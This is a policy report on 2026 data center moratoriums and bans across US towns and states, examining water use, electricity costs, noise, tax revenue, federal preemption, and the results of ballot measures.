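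On May 11 the Cave City council rejected those rules in front of a standing-room-only crowd and agreed to pursue a one-year moratorium. The council approved the moratorium 4–1 on first reading on May 18, and by the same vote on second reading two days later, in a meeting that took less than three minutes. WNKY's *Cave City approves one-year moratorium with second reading* reports that Denny Doyle cast the only vote against it both times. The moratorium covers applications for data centers and similar computing facilities. Some residents wanted a permanent ban for the whole Mammoth Cave region.

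The moratorium gave Cave City time to write stricter rules, but it may have come too late for one project. On June 8, Kentucky Industrial Alliance sued the city and the planning commission. The company says it submitted a development plan before the moratorium took effect, and it wants a judge to make officials consider that plan (Wilson (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges Cave City data center moratorium*). The city had no data center rules when it passed the moratorium, so if the company wins, officials may have to judge its plan under a code that was not written for data centers.

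### Property rights and growth

Most of these places vote Republican, and their officials were uneasy about telling landowners what they could build. Holcomb said Hill County's pause was "in no way, shape or form" meant to impair anyone's property rights, and called it a public safety measure. But it stopped owners from using their land for a lawful purpose. The four landowners selling to RCM stood to gain roughly $74 million over the appraised value of their farmland, and would have lost that gain if the deal had collapsed.

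Brassell admitted that he found it hard to balance property rights against the county's future. He ultimately argued for local control, saying that some rural counties would welcome data centers and the state should "let Hill County do what it wants". State legislators had told him that they were concerned about property rights and that Governor Greg Abbott and President Trump both wanted more data centers.

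In Florida, officials found it easier to support both growth and a pause. Hernando commissioner John Allocco said he did not oppose data centers but wanted protections for water and neighbors before anyone proposed one (Tampa Bay 28's *Hernando County leaders move forward with moratorium, regulations for data centers*). Pellegrino, a critic of Citrus County's pause, said it would only send jobs and investment to neighboring communities. That objection would be stronger if a company had a project ready to build, but nobody had announced one in Citrus.

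Republicans disagreed about a moratorium in Hood County. Republican legislators had warned the county against passing one, but the local party chairman, Greg Harrell, said he was "really disappointed" when the second moratorium failed. The Hood County Commissioners Court then unanimously asked Abbott to call a special legislative session. Its *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026) took most of its language from the state party's executive committee. Commissioner Kevin Andrews, who had voted against the pause, offered to march with residents at the state capitol. Residents, who had already held a rally there, asked him where he had been (Texas Scorecard's *Hood County rejects data center moratorium, pressures DA on appraisal district audit*).

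## What the figures on water, electricity bills and noise show

Residents at most of these hearings talked about water, electricity bills and noise, while developers and their allies talked about jobs and tax revenue. Both sides used figures that were accurate for one place or year but misleading for another, and a few other figures were wrong.

### Water that evaporates and water that circulates

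Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. With evaporative cooling, water evaporates in cooling towers and the vapor carries the heat away. This takes little electricity, but the operator has to keep adding water. A closed loop recirculates the same liquid. If fans remove its heat, as in Microsoft's plan for Lowell, the building needs almost no water for cooling but more power. Some operators run a closed loop at the chips and evaporate water outdoors to cool the loop, so readers can't tell from the words "closed loop" in an application how much water a project will use.

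Water figures can also measure different things. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a pipe, river or well, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Sites evaporate the most water in hot weather, so their use on a peak day can be several times their daily average for the year.

### Charlotte's 1.2 million gallons

Charlotte estimates summer water use at the data center near University Place at up to 1.2 million gallons a day, about as much as 4,000 homes use, according to WFAE. That is 300 gallons a day per home, which is normal for an American household.

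The estimate is physically plausible. Evaporative cooling takes about 9,400 gallons a day per megawatt, so 1.2 million gallons a day could cool nearly 130 MW. The city expected the site to have 300 to 500 MW of capacity, which is consistent with the estimate if evaporation does only part of the cooling.

Staff said the data center would use at most 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. That is about 1 percent of the 124.55 million gallons of drinking water that Charlotte Water, the city's utility, pumps on an average day. Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026), which identified the developer as AREP, reported that all the utility's customers together use only 11 million gallons a day, which would make the share 11 percent. The 11 million figure can't be right, because at 300 gallons per home it would supply fewer than 37,000 homes, far too few for North Carolina's largest city.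 Axios also reported that the unfinished site "uses" 1.2 million gallons a day, presenting the summer maximum as current use.

The comparison with 4,000 homes is a fair measure of how much water the utility has to supply. But it understates how much water the region loses, because households return most of their indoor water through the sewers, while an evaporative cooling system returns little.

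Other sites show how much the type of number matters:

| Site | Gallons a day | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| AREP, Charlotte | 1.2 million | City staff's estimate of the summer maximum |
| Google, The Dalles, Oregon | 1.2 million | Average withdrawal in 2024 |
| Proposed 900 MW project, Edgecombe County, North Carolina | 500,000 | Developer's estimate |
| Proposed data center, Newton County, Georgia | 6 million | Capacity the developer requested |

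Google's campus in The Dalles probably uses much more water over a year than AREP's would, since its 1.2 million gallons a day is an average. The utility that supplies it is also much smaller. The city system serves 12,494 people, according to the website TapWaterData, so the campus uses about 95 gallons a day per person served, close to what a person uses at home.

The Edgecombe project would use about twice as much power as AREP's but less than half as much water, according to the estimate its developer gave the county (WFAE, 2026). The cooling design could easily explain the difference, and it is also why the developer of the far larger Stratos campus in Utah could plan on less than 900,000 gallons a day. The Edgecombe and Stratos figures are both developers' projections, and neither site has an operating record.

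*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, focuses on peak demand. A utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day, when residents are also watering their lawns. Suppose a data center evaporates 1.2 million gallons a day for 90 days and almost nothing for the rest of the year. Its annual average is about 296,000 gallons a day, but the utility needs enough capacity for about four times that. In Newton County, the request for 6 million gallons a day could have used up the entire surplus, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

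Opponents exaggerate when they say that one data center will drain a large city's water supply, but the fear is reasonable in a small water system or a dry basin. Reason's claim that data centers use about as much water as an office building is true only of those that don't use evaporation for cooling. A council can find out whether a data center does by asking for its maximum daily withdrawal and the share that evaporates. It can then write both figures into the permit.

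### Four effects on other people's bills

The effect on electricity bills is harder to work out, because a data center can push other customers' rates up in some ways and down in another:

- In a wholesale energy market, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all of them. Extra demand brings in costlier plants, so everyone's power costs more.
- Some grids also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price that clears the auction again goes to every plant.
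- New lines, substations and power plants for a data center can add to everyone's rates, which was the worry at Baltimore Peninsula.
- A large new customer also helps to pay for the utility's existing equipment, which leaves less for everyone else to pay.

Many of the studies that seem to contradict each other measured different items on this list.

### What PJM's capacity auctions cost

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in all or parts of 13 states, including Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates what each capacity auction would have cost without data centers. In the auction held in summer 2026, for the year beginning in June 2028, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, according to the monitor's *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over the last four auctions, they accounted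 for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the total.

An industry-funded study reached a similar conclusion. The Data Center Coalition paid for a review by the consultancy E3, in which Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, attributed about half of the first big jump in PJM's capacity price to growing demand, mainly from data centers. The other half came from changes such as power plant retirements and new market rules. (E3 measured a share of the price increase and the monitor a share of the total cost, so the two figures are not quite comparable.)

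Much of this money pays for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist yet. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, using a forecast of demand. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. Some planned data centers may never open. In Seattle, inquiries totaling 369 MW began to shrink within weeks.

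The $16.4 billion is also not what customers will pay. According to Power Magazine, PJM pointed out that the auction price doesn't apply to power that utilities supply themselves or have under contract.

In the first half of 2026, the total cost of wholesale power in PJM was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. PJM's market monitor calculated that it would have been $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices. That difference of about $11 accounts for at most 29 percent of the year's increase. The cost of energy itself rose by more than $23, partly because of a spike in January. Data centers probably contributed to that rise too, but the $11 estimate covers only capacity, a limit that Utility Dive (2026) noted in a later version of the estimate.

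### The rise in Baltimore's bills

The same auctions account for much of the anger in Baltimore. Maryland's People's Counsel, a state office that represents residential customers, estimated that two auctions would add $16.49 a month to a typical Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) bill by 2026–27, compared with 2024–25. Credits connected with two old power plants near the city would cut that increase by about $4.20, to roughly $12.

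Data centers caused only part of that increase. PJM had left the two plants out of the first auction's supply, which may have raised the total cost by as much as $5 billion, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*. PJM counted them in the next auction, but by then forecast demand had risen by more than 5,400 MW, mostly because of data centers, and the price hit its cap.

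By summer 2026 BGE's supply cost was about 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 10.2 a year earlier. That adds about $21 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Why is my summer BGE bill so high?* (2026) attributes most of the rise in the capacity part of this cost, and some of the rise in the energy part, to data centers. But BGE's charge for delivering power has also risen by a third since 2020, which adds about $11 a month for the same household. That increase mostly paid for the utility's own spending on poles, wires and substations.

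Maryland customers also pay for power lines. BGE asked for financial incentives to build transmission projects in Maryland, estimated at $634 million, that serve data centers in northern Virginia. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel contested the request. Lapp (2026), who heads the office, calculated that PJM had assigned Maryland about $2 billion in regional transmission costs from three rounds of planning. His office advocates for households and is challenging these charges, so PJM would probably describe them differently.

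Residents were therefore right that data centers, mostly outside Maryland, had raised their bills, though not by the whole amount.

### Why some studies find higher prices and others find lower ones

Growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise average US power costs by 6 to 29 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario, and by up to 57 percent in the worst-affected regions, according to North Carolina State University's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026). Researchers there, at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere modeled the increase with software that finds the cheapest way to build and run power plants across 26 regions of the lower 48 states. They ran it with and without that growth.

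Despite that title, the study measured wholesale prices. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, a wholesale increase of 6 to 29 percent raises the bill by 3 to 15 percent. The study also found that spreading data centers around the country would reduce the regional spikes but hardly change the national average. A town that drives a project to another part of the country may therefore lower prices in its own region but raise them in the other.

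*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, estimates how much data centers have already raised wholesale electricity prices. The three economists listed the fuel-burning power plants in each region with their running costs, calculated the cheapest way to meet demand in every hour, and then repeated the calculation without the data centers. They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money went to plants that were already cheap enough to run without the added demand and now received a higher price.

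These results depend heavily on assumptions. Only about two-thirds of the data centers in the economists' data had a reported power capacity, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that capacity the data centers use. In March, Kay and colleagues had estimated the national effect at 2 to 6 percent, using a simpler model in which regions did not trade power.

Studies of retail rates, which households pay, tend to find small effects or savings. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, used a method designed to separate cause from coincidence. It concluded that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026). E3's review cites a study of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, where the average site paid $3.4 million more than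 it cost to serve.

A University of Southern California study compared prices before and after data centers opened, using areas without new ones as a control. Wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after an opening. But when a utility's data center capacity doubled, its residential prices were only 0.62 percent higher, less than $1 a month for a typical household. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from a think tank critical of wind and solar power, reports that this effect appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. The brief acknowledges that its retail result is a correlation and that most grids still had spare capacity at the time.

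That last point probably explains most of the disagreement. EPRI's data end in 2024, and PJM's first very high capacity price did not take effect until June 2025. A new data center helps pay for idle plants if the grid has them, but raises the price for everybody if the grid is short of plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group likewise found in *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) that prices had historically fallen in states with growing demand, but warned that recent trends in PJM might break the pattern.

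Outside PJM, other causes have often raised bills more than data centers have. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google's charitable arm, notes that in California, for instance, wildfire costs make up about 17 percent of what utilities collect. The claim that data centers have raised bills nationwide is not well supported. The industry replies that there is no evidence of other customers subsidizing data centers, but this relies mostly on data from before the shortage.

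### A worked example of cost shifting

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges every customer $50 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A data center plans to use another 2 million megawatt-hours a year, or about 230 MW running continuously. The utility has to build equipment for it, and everyone continues to pay the same average rate.

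| What happens | Fixed cost per MWh | Change in a 900 kWh monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $50.00 | None |
| It opens, and its equipment costs $60 million a year | $46.67 | $3.00 lower |
| It opens, and its equipment costs $200 million a year | $58.33 | $7.50 higher |
| The utility builds the $60 million equipment, but the data center never opens | $56.00 | $5.40 higher |

At the old rate, the data center would pay $100 million a year. Other customers gain if its equipment costs less than that and lose if it costs more.

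### What large-load tariffs prevent

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very big customers, mainly to prevent the outcome in the last row. E3 counted at least 38 new ones between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them in the last two years.

AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because it could not keep up with demand, according to Power Magazine. The halt covered a whole region and lasted more than two years, longer than almost any township's pause. AEP Ohio asked the state's utility regulator, PUCO, for a data center tariff in May 2024. The regulator approved one in July 2025 and ordered the company to end the halt as soon as possible.

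The tariff applies to new data centers above 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than that. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. The previous minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. According to AEP, the contract lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full power, and customers must prove they can pay. Customers that leave early must pay three years' minimum charges, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*.

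Consumers Energy, which would supply Microsoft's campus in Lowell, Michigan, has similar terms with a higher threshold. Its tariff covers customers of 100 MW or more, including those that reach 100 MW by combining sites of at least 20 MW each. Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025) reports that these customers must sign contracts of at least 15 years. After a build-up period of up to five years, they must pay for at least 80 percent of their contracted capacity each month, according to Varnum's *MPSC approves Consumers Energy tariff for large data centers*. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum bill for every remaining month, and customers usually have to put up half of that amount as collateral.

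In the example above, an 80 percent minimum would have the missing data center pay $80 million a year. That exceeds the $60 million for its equipment, so other customers' bills would fall by $1.80 a month instead of rising by $5.40. If the equipment cost $200 million, though, their bills would still rise by $10.80 a month. Minimum billing protects households when a data center sits empty, but not when its rate is too low to cover the equipment.

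Consumers Energy (2026) promised in a handout posted by Dorr Township that data centers would "Pay ALL costs for their energy use and infrastructure". That promise was premature because the state commission, according to Planet Detroit, left the division of costs among customers to later rate cases.

A utility's tariff also has no effect on PJM's auctions. AEP Ohio's households pay the higher capacity price even if every local data center meets its minimum bill. The monitor proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. Those that could not supply their own power plants would buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, Utility Dive reported.

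### Noise and backup generators

People arguing over noise rarely offered measurements. A decibel figure also means little without the distance at which it was measured. Sound from one source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and ten equal sources are 10 decibels louder than one. Manufacturers typically rate a large diesel generator in a soundproofed enclosure at 75 to 85 decibels from 23 feet away. At 740 feet, that falls to 45 to 55 decibels, quieter than normal conversation. If a hundred of these generators ran at once during a power cut, the level at 740 feet could reach 65 to 75 decibels, closer to the sound of a vacuum cleaner. Walls, hills and wind can change these figures.

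Cooling fans are a more persistent noise problem than generators because they run day and night, while operators usually test generators briefly, a few at a time. The fans often produce a low hum, and most noise ordinances use a decibel scale (dBA) that gives little weight to low frequencies. A data center can therefore comply with the limit and still keep its neighbors awake. A town can reduce this risk by setting a separate limit on the dBC scale, which gives low frequencies more weight, and by measuring at the nearest homes after the building opens.

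Reason's claim that data centers make little noise is much less convincing for a site beside a subdivision than for a remote one like Stratos.

Pollution from the generators depends on how long they run. Federal rules let large emergency diesels emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. A site with 300 MW of these generators, each tested at full power for an hour a month, could emit about 23 metric tons a year. Running them all for 100 hours in a year when the grid was unreliable would add more than 190 tons. Modern exhaust controls cut nitrogen oxides by around 90 percent, so a county could require those controls instead of banning diesel.

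### Jobs and tax revenue

Most data center jobs are in construction, so both sides can cite accurate job numbers. Central Pines Regional Council (2026), which advises local governments around Raleigh and Durham, notes that hyperscale projects can add billions of dollars to the tax base but usually need only a few highly skilled employees once they are running. The Dallas Fed paper cites research finding that state incentives attract data centers and investment, but without a matching increase in local technology jobs.

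A data center can produce the promised tax revenue, but the amount depends on what the state lets a locality tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets much of its data center revenue by taxing the computers inside the buildings. Ohio and New Jersey mostly don't tax business equipment. Suppose a data center has a $500 million building and $2 billion of computers, and the local property tax rate is 1 percent. A county that taxes both would collect $25 million a year, while one that taxes only the building would collect $5 million. An abatement could reduce either amount.

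Revenue from computers is also less stable, because they lose value quickly. If the owner did not replace the $2 billion of equipment and it was worth $400 million after five years, the first county's $25 million would fall to $9 million. A council that plans to pay for schools this way needs to know how often the operator expects to replace its equipment and whether the agreement requires it to.

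## How voters, states and the federal government responded

The Trump administration has promoted data centers since 2025, but it has not tried to stop towns from using zoning to keep them out. In 2026 some states also restricted data centers, and voters backed limits in nearly every local election on the subject.

### Faster federal permits

President Donald Trump's July 23, 2025, executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and to the power plants, transmission lines and chips they depend on. Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives or other financial support for large projects. He told other agencies to find or create categorical exclusions, which let a type of project skip a full environmental review. The Interior, Energy and Defense departments were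 to make federal land available, including land on military bases.

The order does not mention local zoning. A data center on private farmland may need only one or two federal permits, such as one to fill a wetland. Microsoft's main obstacle in Lowell, Michigan, was a rezoning, which no federal agency can speed up.

The administration also tried to address complaints about electricity bills. Seven technology companies signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise that their data centers would not raise household bills, according to Kraus's *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (2026). The promise is hard to keep in full where data centers push up PJM's capacity prices.

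Some Republicans wanted to make the pledge binding. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama called for that in September, Everett (2026) reported in *Britt*. By then the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to pay for their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The regulators could still reject the idea. Congress has used this approach since 1978 because states set retail electricity rates.

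On September 17, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the bill in the Senate. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reported that he thought it did not go far enough and proposed an alternative. (One senator could stop it presumably because its supporters had asked for unanimous consent.)

Trump appealed directly to local officials. At a White House event around August 20, he said that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center, "I would absolutely want it," Route Fifty reported. On August 31 he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026) reports that he was still making this argument in late November.

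### What federal law can override

Congress could override local zoning of data centers. The Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state and local law, and data centers serve customers across state lines, which gives Congress a basis for regulating them. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. Under that act, a town still decides where cell towers go, but it may not prohibit wireless service altogether or reject a tower over radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers would work much like Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning.

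A president cannot do this alone, because an executive order needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. Federal land offers a partial way around local rules, but Kraus probably overstates it in writing that building there could bypass state restrictions altogether. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let a state require a permit from a private mining company on federal land. But the Court distinguished environmental regulation from land-use planning, and a moratorium looks more like planning. So a data center could probably be built on an army base despite a county's moratorium, but it might still need a state air or water permit.

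The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20, recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but not "State zoning laws, including state authorities, to determine the placement of AI infrastructure". Towns get their zoning power from the state, so the exception presumably covers them too. The framework itself has no legal force.

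The exception may also be narrow. Kraus notes that if a data center law does not "determine the placement" of a building, the White House could treat it as regulation of AI development, a power it wants to take away from the states. Baltimore's pause fits the exception easily because it makes data centers a prohibited use, while a cap on water or electricity use fits less well.

Developers could also sue under existing federal law. WilmerHale expects some to invoke the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade. That argument would be hard to make against most of the local pauses, because they treat local and out-of-state developers alike.

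### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. The bill would halt construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones nationwide. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24, according to WilmerHale.

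The halt has no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passed a law on AI that met a long list of conditions, described by Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*:

- The government would review AI products for safety and effectiveness before companies released them.
- The law would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates with the public.
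- Data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive taxpayer subsidies.
- Residents would be able to approve or reject projects locally, and builders would have to use union labor.

Under the bill, the Energy Department would also publish details of each project from the time a developer acquired the land, which would largely end the secrecy that frustrated residents in Seattle and Leavenworth County. The bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

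Thompson and Richesin thought the bill's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics". The bill has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it. Its purpose also differs from that of local pauses such as Charlotte's, which was meant to give the city time to write rules for the buildings. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would pause data centers to make Congress regulate what companies do with the computers inside. Under the bill, a county that had solved its water and noise problems would still have to wait.

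### Statewide pauses, and a state that forbids local ones

Legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums by June 8, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), but few of the proposals advanced far. Some proposals set size thresholds, which ranged from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin.

| State | Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
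| Maine | Bill LD 307 | Data centers above 20 MW, until November 2027 | Vetoed April 24, 2026 |
| New York | Executive Order 62 | Discretionary environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW | One year from July 14, 2026 |
| Texas | Governor's order | New data center connections to the grid | Issued by August 10, 2026, pending an audit |
| West Virginia | 2025 state law | Local limits on data centers that the state has certified | Bars those limits |

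Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it over one site, the former Androscoggin paper mill in the town of Jay, where work on a data center was already under way. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted Jay. After the veto, data center opponents in other states turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState.

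On June 4, New York's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, after cutting its length from three years to one. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On July 14 she issued an executive order that created the first statewide pause to take effect in the country, with a higher threshold and a narrower scope than the bill. Under the order, state officials stop issuing discretionary environmental permits, which they can refuse or attach conditions to. Towns can still approve site plans, and projects that already have their permits can go ahead. The bill would also have stopped data centers from starting operations.

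The higher threshold probably makes little practical difference. The Rockefeller Institute described five projects proposed in New York, in or near Tonawanda, Massena, Ilion, Albany and Lysander, that would together draw about 1,600 MW. The smallest would draw 180 MW, so all five exceed both thresholds. The exemption for projects that need no discretionary permit matters more, but a large data center rarely qualifies. The project near Massena, for example, would have 316 diesel generators, so it would almost certainly need an air permit.

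During the pause, the state's Department of Public Service will study energy, water and air quality. The state will also issue guidelines for towns negotiating with developers over payments, local hiring and wages. WilmerHale says Hochul's decision not to sign the bill may suggest she doubted that the concerns were well founded.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a statewide pause on new grid connections for data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The pause lasts until an audit involving ERCOT, the grid operator, is complete, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). A connection pause does not stop a developer from getting local permits or clearing land, and it has less effect on a data center that generates its own power.

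The order came two months after Hill County dropped its own pause under threat of damages. Texas leaders therefore accepted that a pause could be reasonable, but only if the state imposed it. Texas cities have more authority than counties. San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers when it made them ineligible under its zoning code, and State Senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

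West Virginia's 2025 law, which protects state-certified data centers, is the clearest case of a state overriding local governments. South Dakota did the opposite on March 30, 2026, with Senate Bill 135, which bars the state from preempting local limits on data centers and makes operators pay the full cost of supplying them with electricity. A later legislature could still repeal the protection for local governments.

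Reason doubts that other states will follow West Virginia. Many states have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but governors who once tried to attract data centers are now restricting them. They have also hesitated to copy New York, E&E News reported in August. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, cited the lack of a statewide moratorium in Idaho when she proposed one for the city in November. The council passed it on November 10, although nobody had applied to build a data center large enough to be covered.

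### What the polls asked

Two poll results from 2026 are nearly identical but measure different opinions. McGuireWoods cites unnamed "recent polls" in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

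The national figure does not show support for a national pause, because a person could oppose a data center nearby and be content with one in another county. The Ohio result is better evidence that people want to slow the whole industry, but it concerns a temporary ban in a state with more than 200 data centers. As reported, neither question covered whether people would accept a data center that paid all its own power costs or cut their property taxes.

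Opinion has also changed quickly. Reason notes that a year earlier, most people had no interest in data centers and those with a view were evenly divided. Opinions formed this recently could shift again, especially if electricity prices fall.

### Monterey Park and the November measures

Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, held one of the first votes on a permanent data center ban. In June, 88 percent of voters approved Measure NDC, which the city council had put on the ballot to amend the city's land-use plan. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, took a less direct approach in April, deciding by 66 percent to 34 to require a public vote before the city could create large tax incremental districts. These districts use future property tax revenue to pay for development.

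On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. The side favoring tighter limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 | Approved |
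| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantee rules | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory questions opposing data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory questions supporting data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezonings and other steps to allow specific projects | 6 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 of 47 by November 4. Ballotpedia's count had reached 52 of 55 by December 1, according to *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026). This implies that two of the eight results added after November 4 went against limits. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December.

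Ohio voters decided 21 of the November measures. They approved 15 limits and defeated six proposals that favored data centers, so press accounts of 21 new restrictions were slightly wrong. Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

### Who puts a question on the ballot

Most measures reach the ballot because opponents collect signatures or because a council sees that a project is controversial. A town whose residents are happy with their data center, or have never thought about one, probably won't vote at all, so the tally doesn't show that 98 percent of American towns would vote against data centers. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents filed 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 they needed, to force a vote on rezoning land for a proposed $6 billion data center. Supporters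 had no reason to petition because the city had already approved the rezoning.

Some votes that data center opponents wanted never happened. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a petition in Joplin, Missouri, that got about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. Data center supporters might have won some of the votes that never happened, but they could well have lost others, like the one in Frederick County, Maryland.

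The tally also gives every question the same weight. Wilmington counts four times because its measures covered four parcels for one project. Nine of the 40 November results were advisory and changed no law. Perry, Ohio, voted only to require financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax incentives, which a supporter of data centers could easily favor. Even Harwood's result is ambiguous, since the proposed review also covered other industrial development.

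Still, selection alone can't easily explain the results. If opponents had chosen only the most favorable places, the questions that asked voters to support data centers should have done better, but all seven failed. Boulder City, Nevada, put its own proposal to allow data centers on the ballot, and voters rejected it. A habit of voting no to anything unfamiliar doesn't explain the results either, because 27 of the 40 required a majority to vote yes. The tally is good evidence that when a data center becomes a public dispute, most voters usually side with its opponents.

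The evidence that data centers decide elections for office is weaker. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, made data centers central to his Senate campaign and beat Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". But Democrats did well across the country in November, so Brown might have won without the issue. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. The issue is a greater political risk for Republicans. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) reported that predominantly Republican states have 75 percent of the data centers under construction and 80 percent of those planned.

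### Who should decide

Supporters of local control argue that the people near a data center bear its noise, traffic and often its demand for water, and know things that distant officials do not. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that communities can have "the most specific conversations around tradeoffs and benefits". She also thinks policymakers should not single out data centers, so she does not expect local control to lead to bans everywhere. Cheyenne, for instance, used local control to reject a pause.

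The case for a national decision is that towns have little reason to consider benefits that go to people elsewhere. Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad, former senators from opposite parties, argued in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026) that outright bans could make the United States lose the AI race with China. Even if each ban is reasonable for the town that passes it, enough of them could leave the country with fewer data centers than most Americans would choose. This argument depends on how much construction the bans stop and how much the country needs. Similar reasoning can also support a national halt, since Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want Congress to decide because they think the risks of AI extend far beyond the towns that host data centers.

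Electricity costs are the best reason to involve the states, because those costs spread across the grid and no township can set the terms on which large customers pay for power. Noise, setbacks and site choice mainly affect the neighbors, so the case for moving those decisions to the state is much weaker.

Pennsylvania has tried to divide the decision in roughly this way. Under rules that its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation", developers must pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to McGuireWoods. Townships still cannot pass a moratorium because of the *Naylor* decision, but they have less need for one if a project requires their consent.

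## How many places acted, and how much construction they stopped

Published totals of local moratoriums and bans range from 54, by the Bipartisan Policy Center's count, to nearly 500. Estimates of how much construction they stopped differ even more. The figures differ mostly because the groups counted different things at different times.

### Why the totals differ

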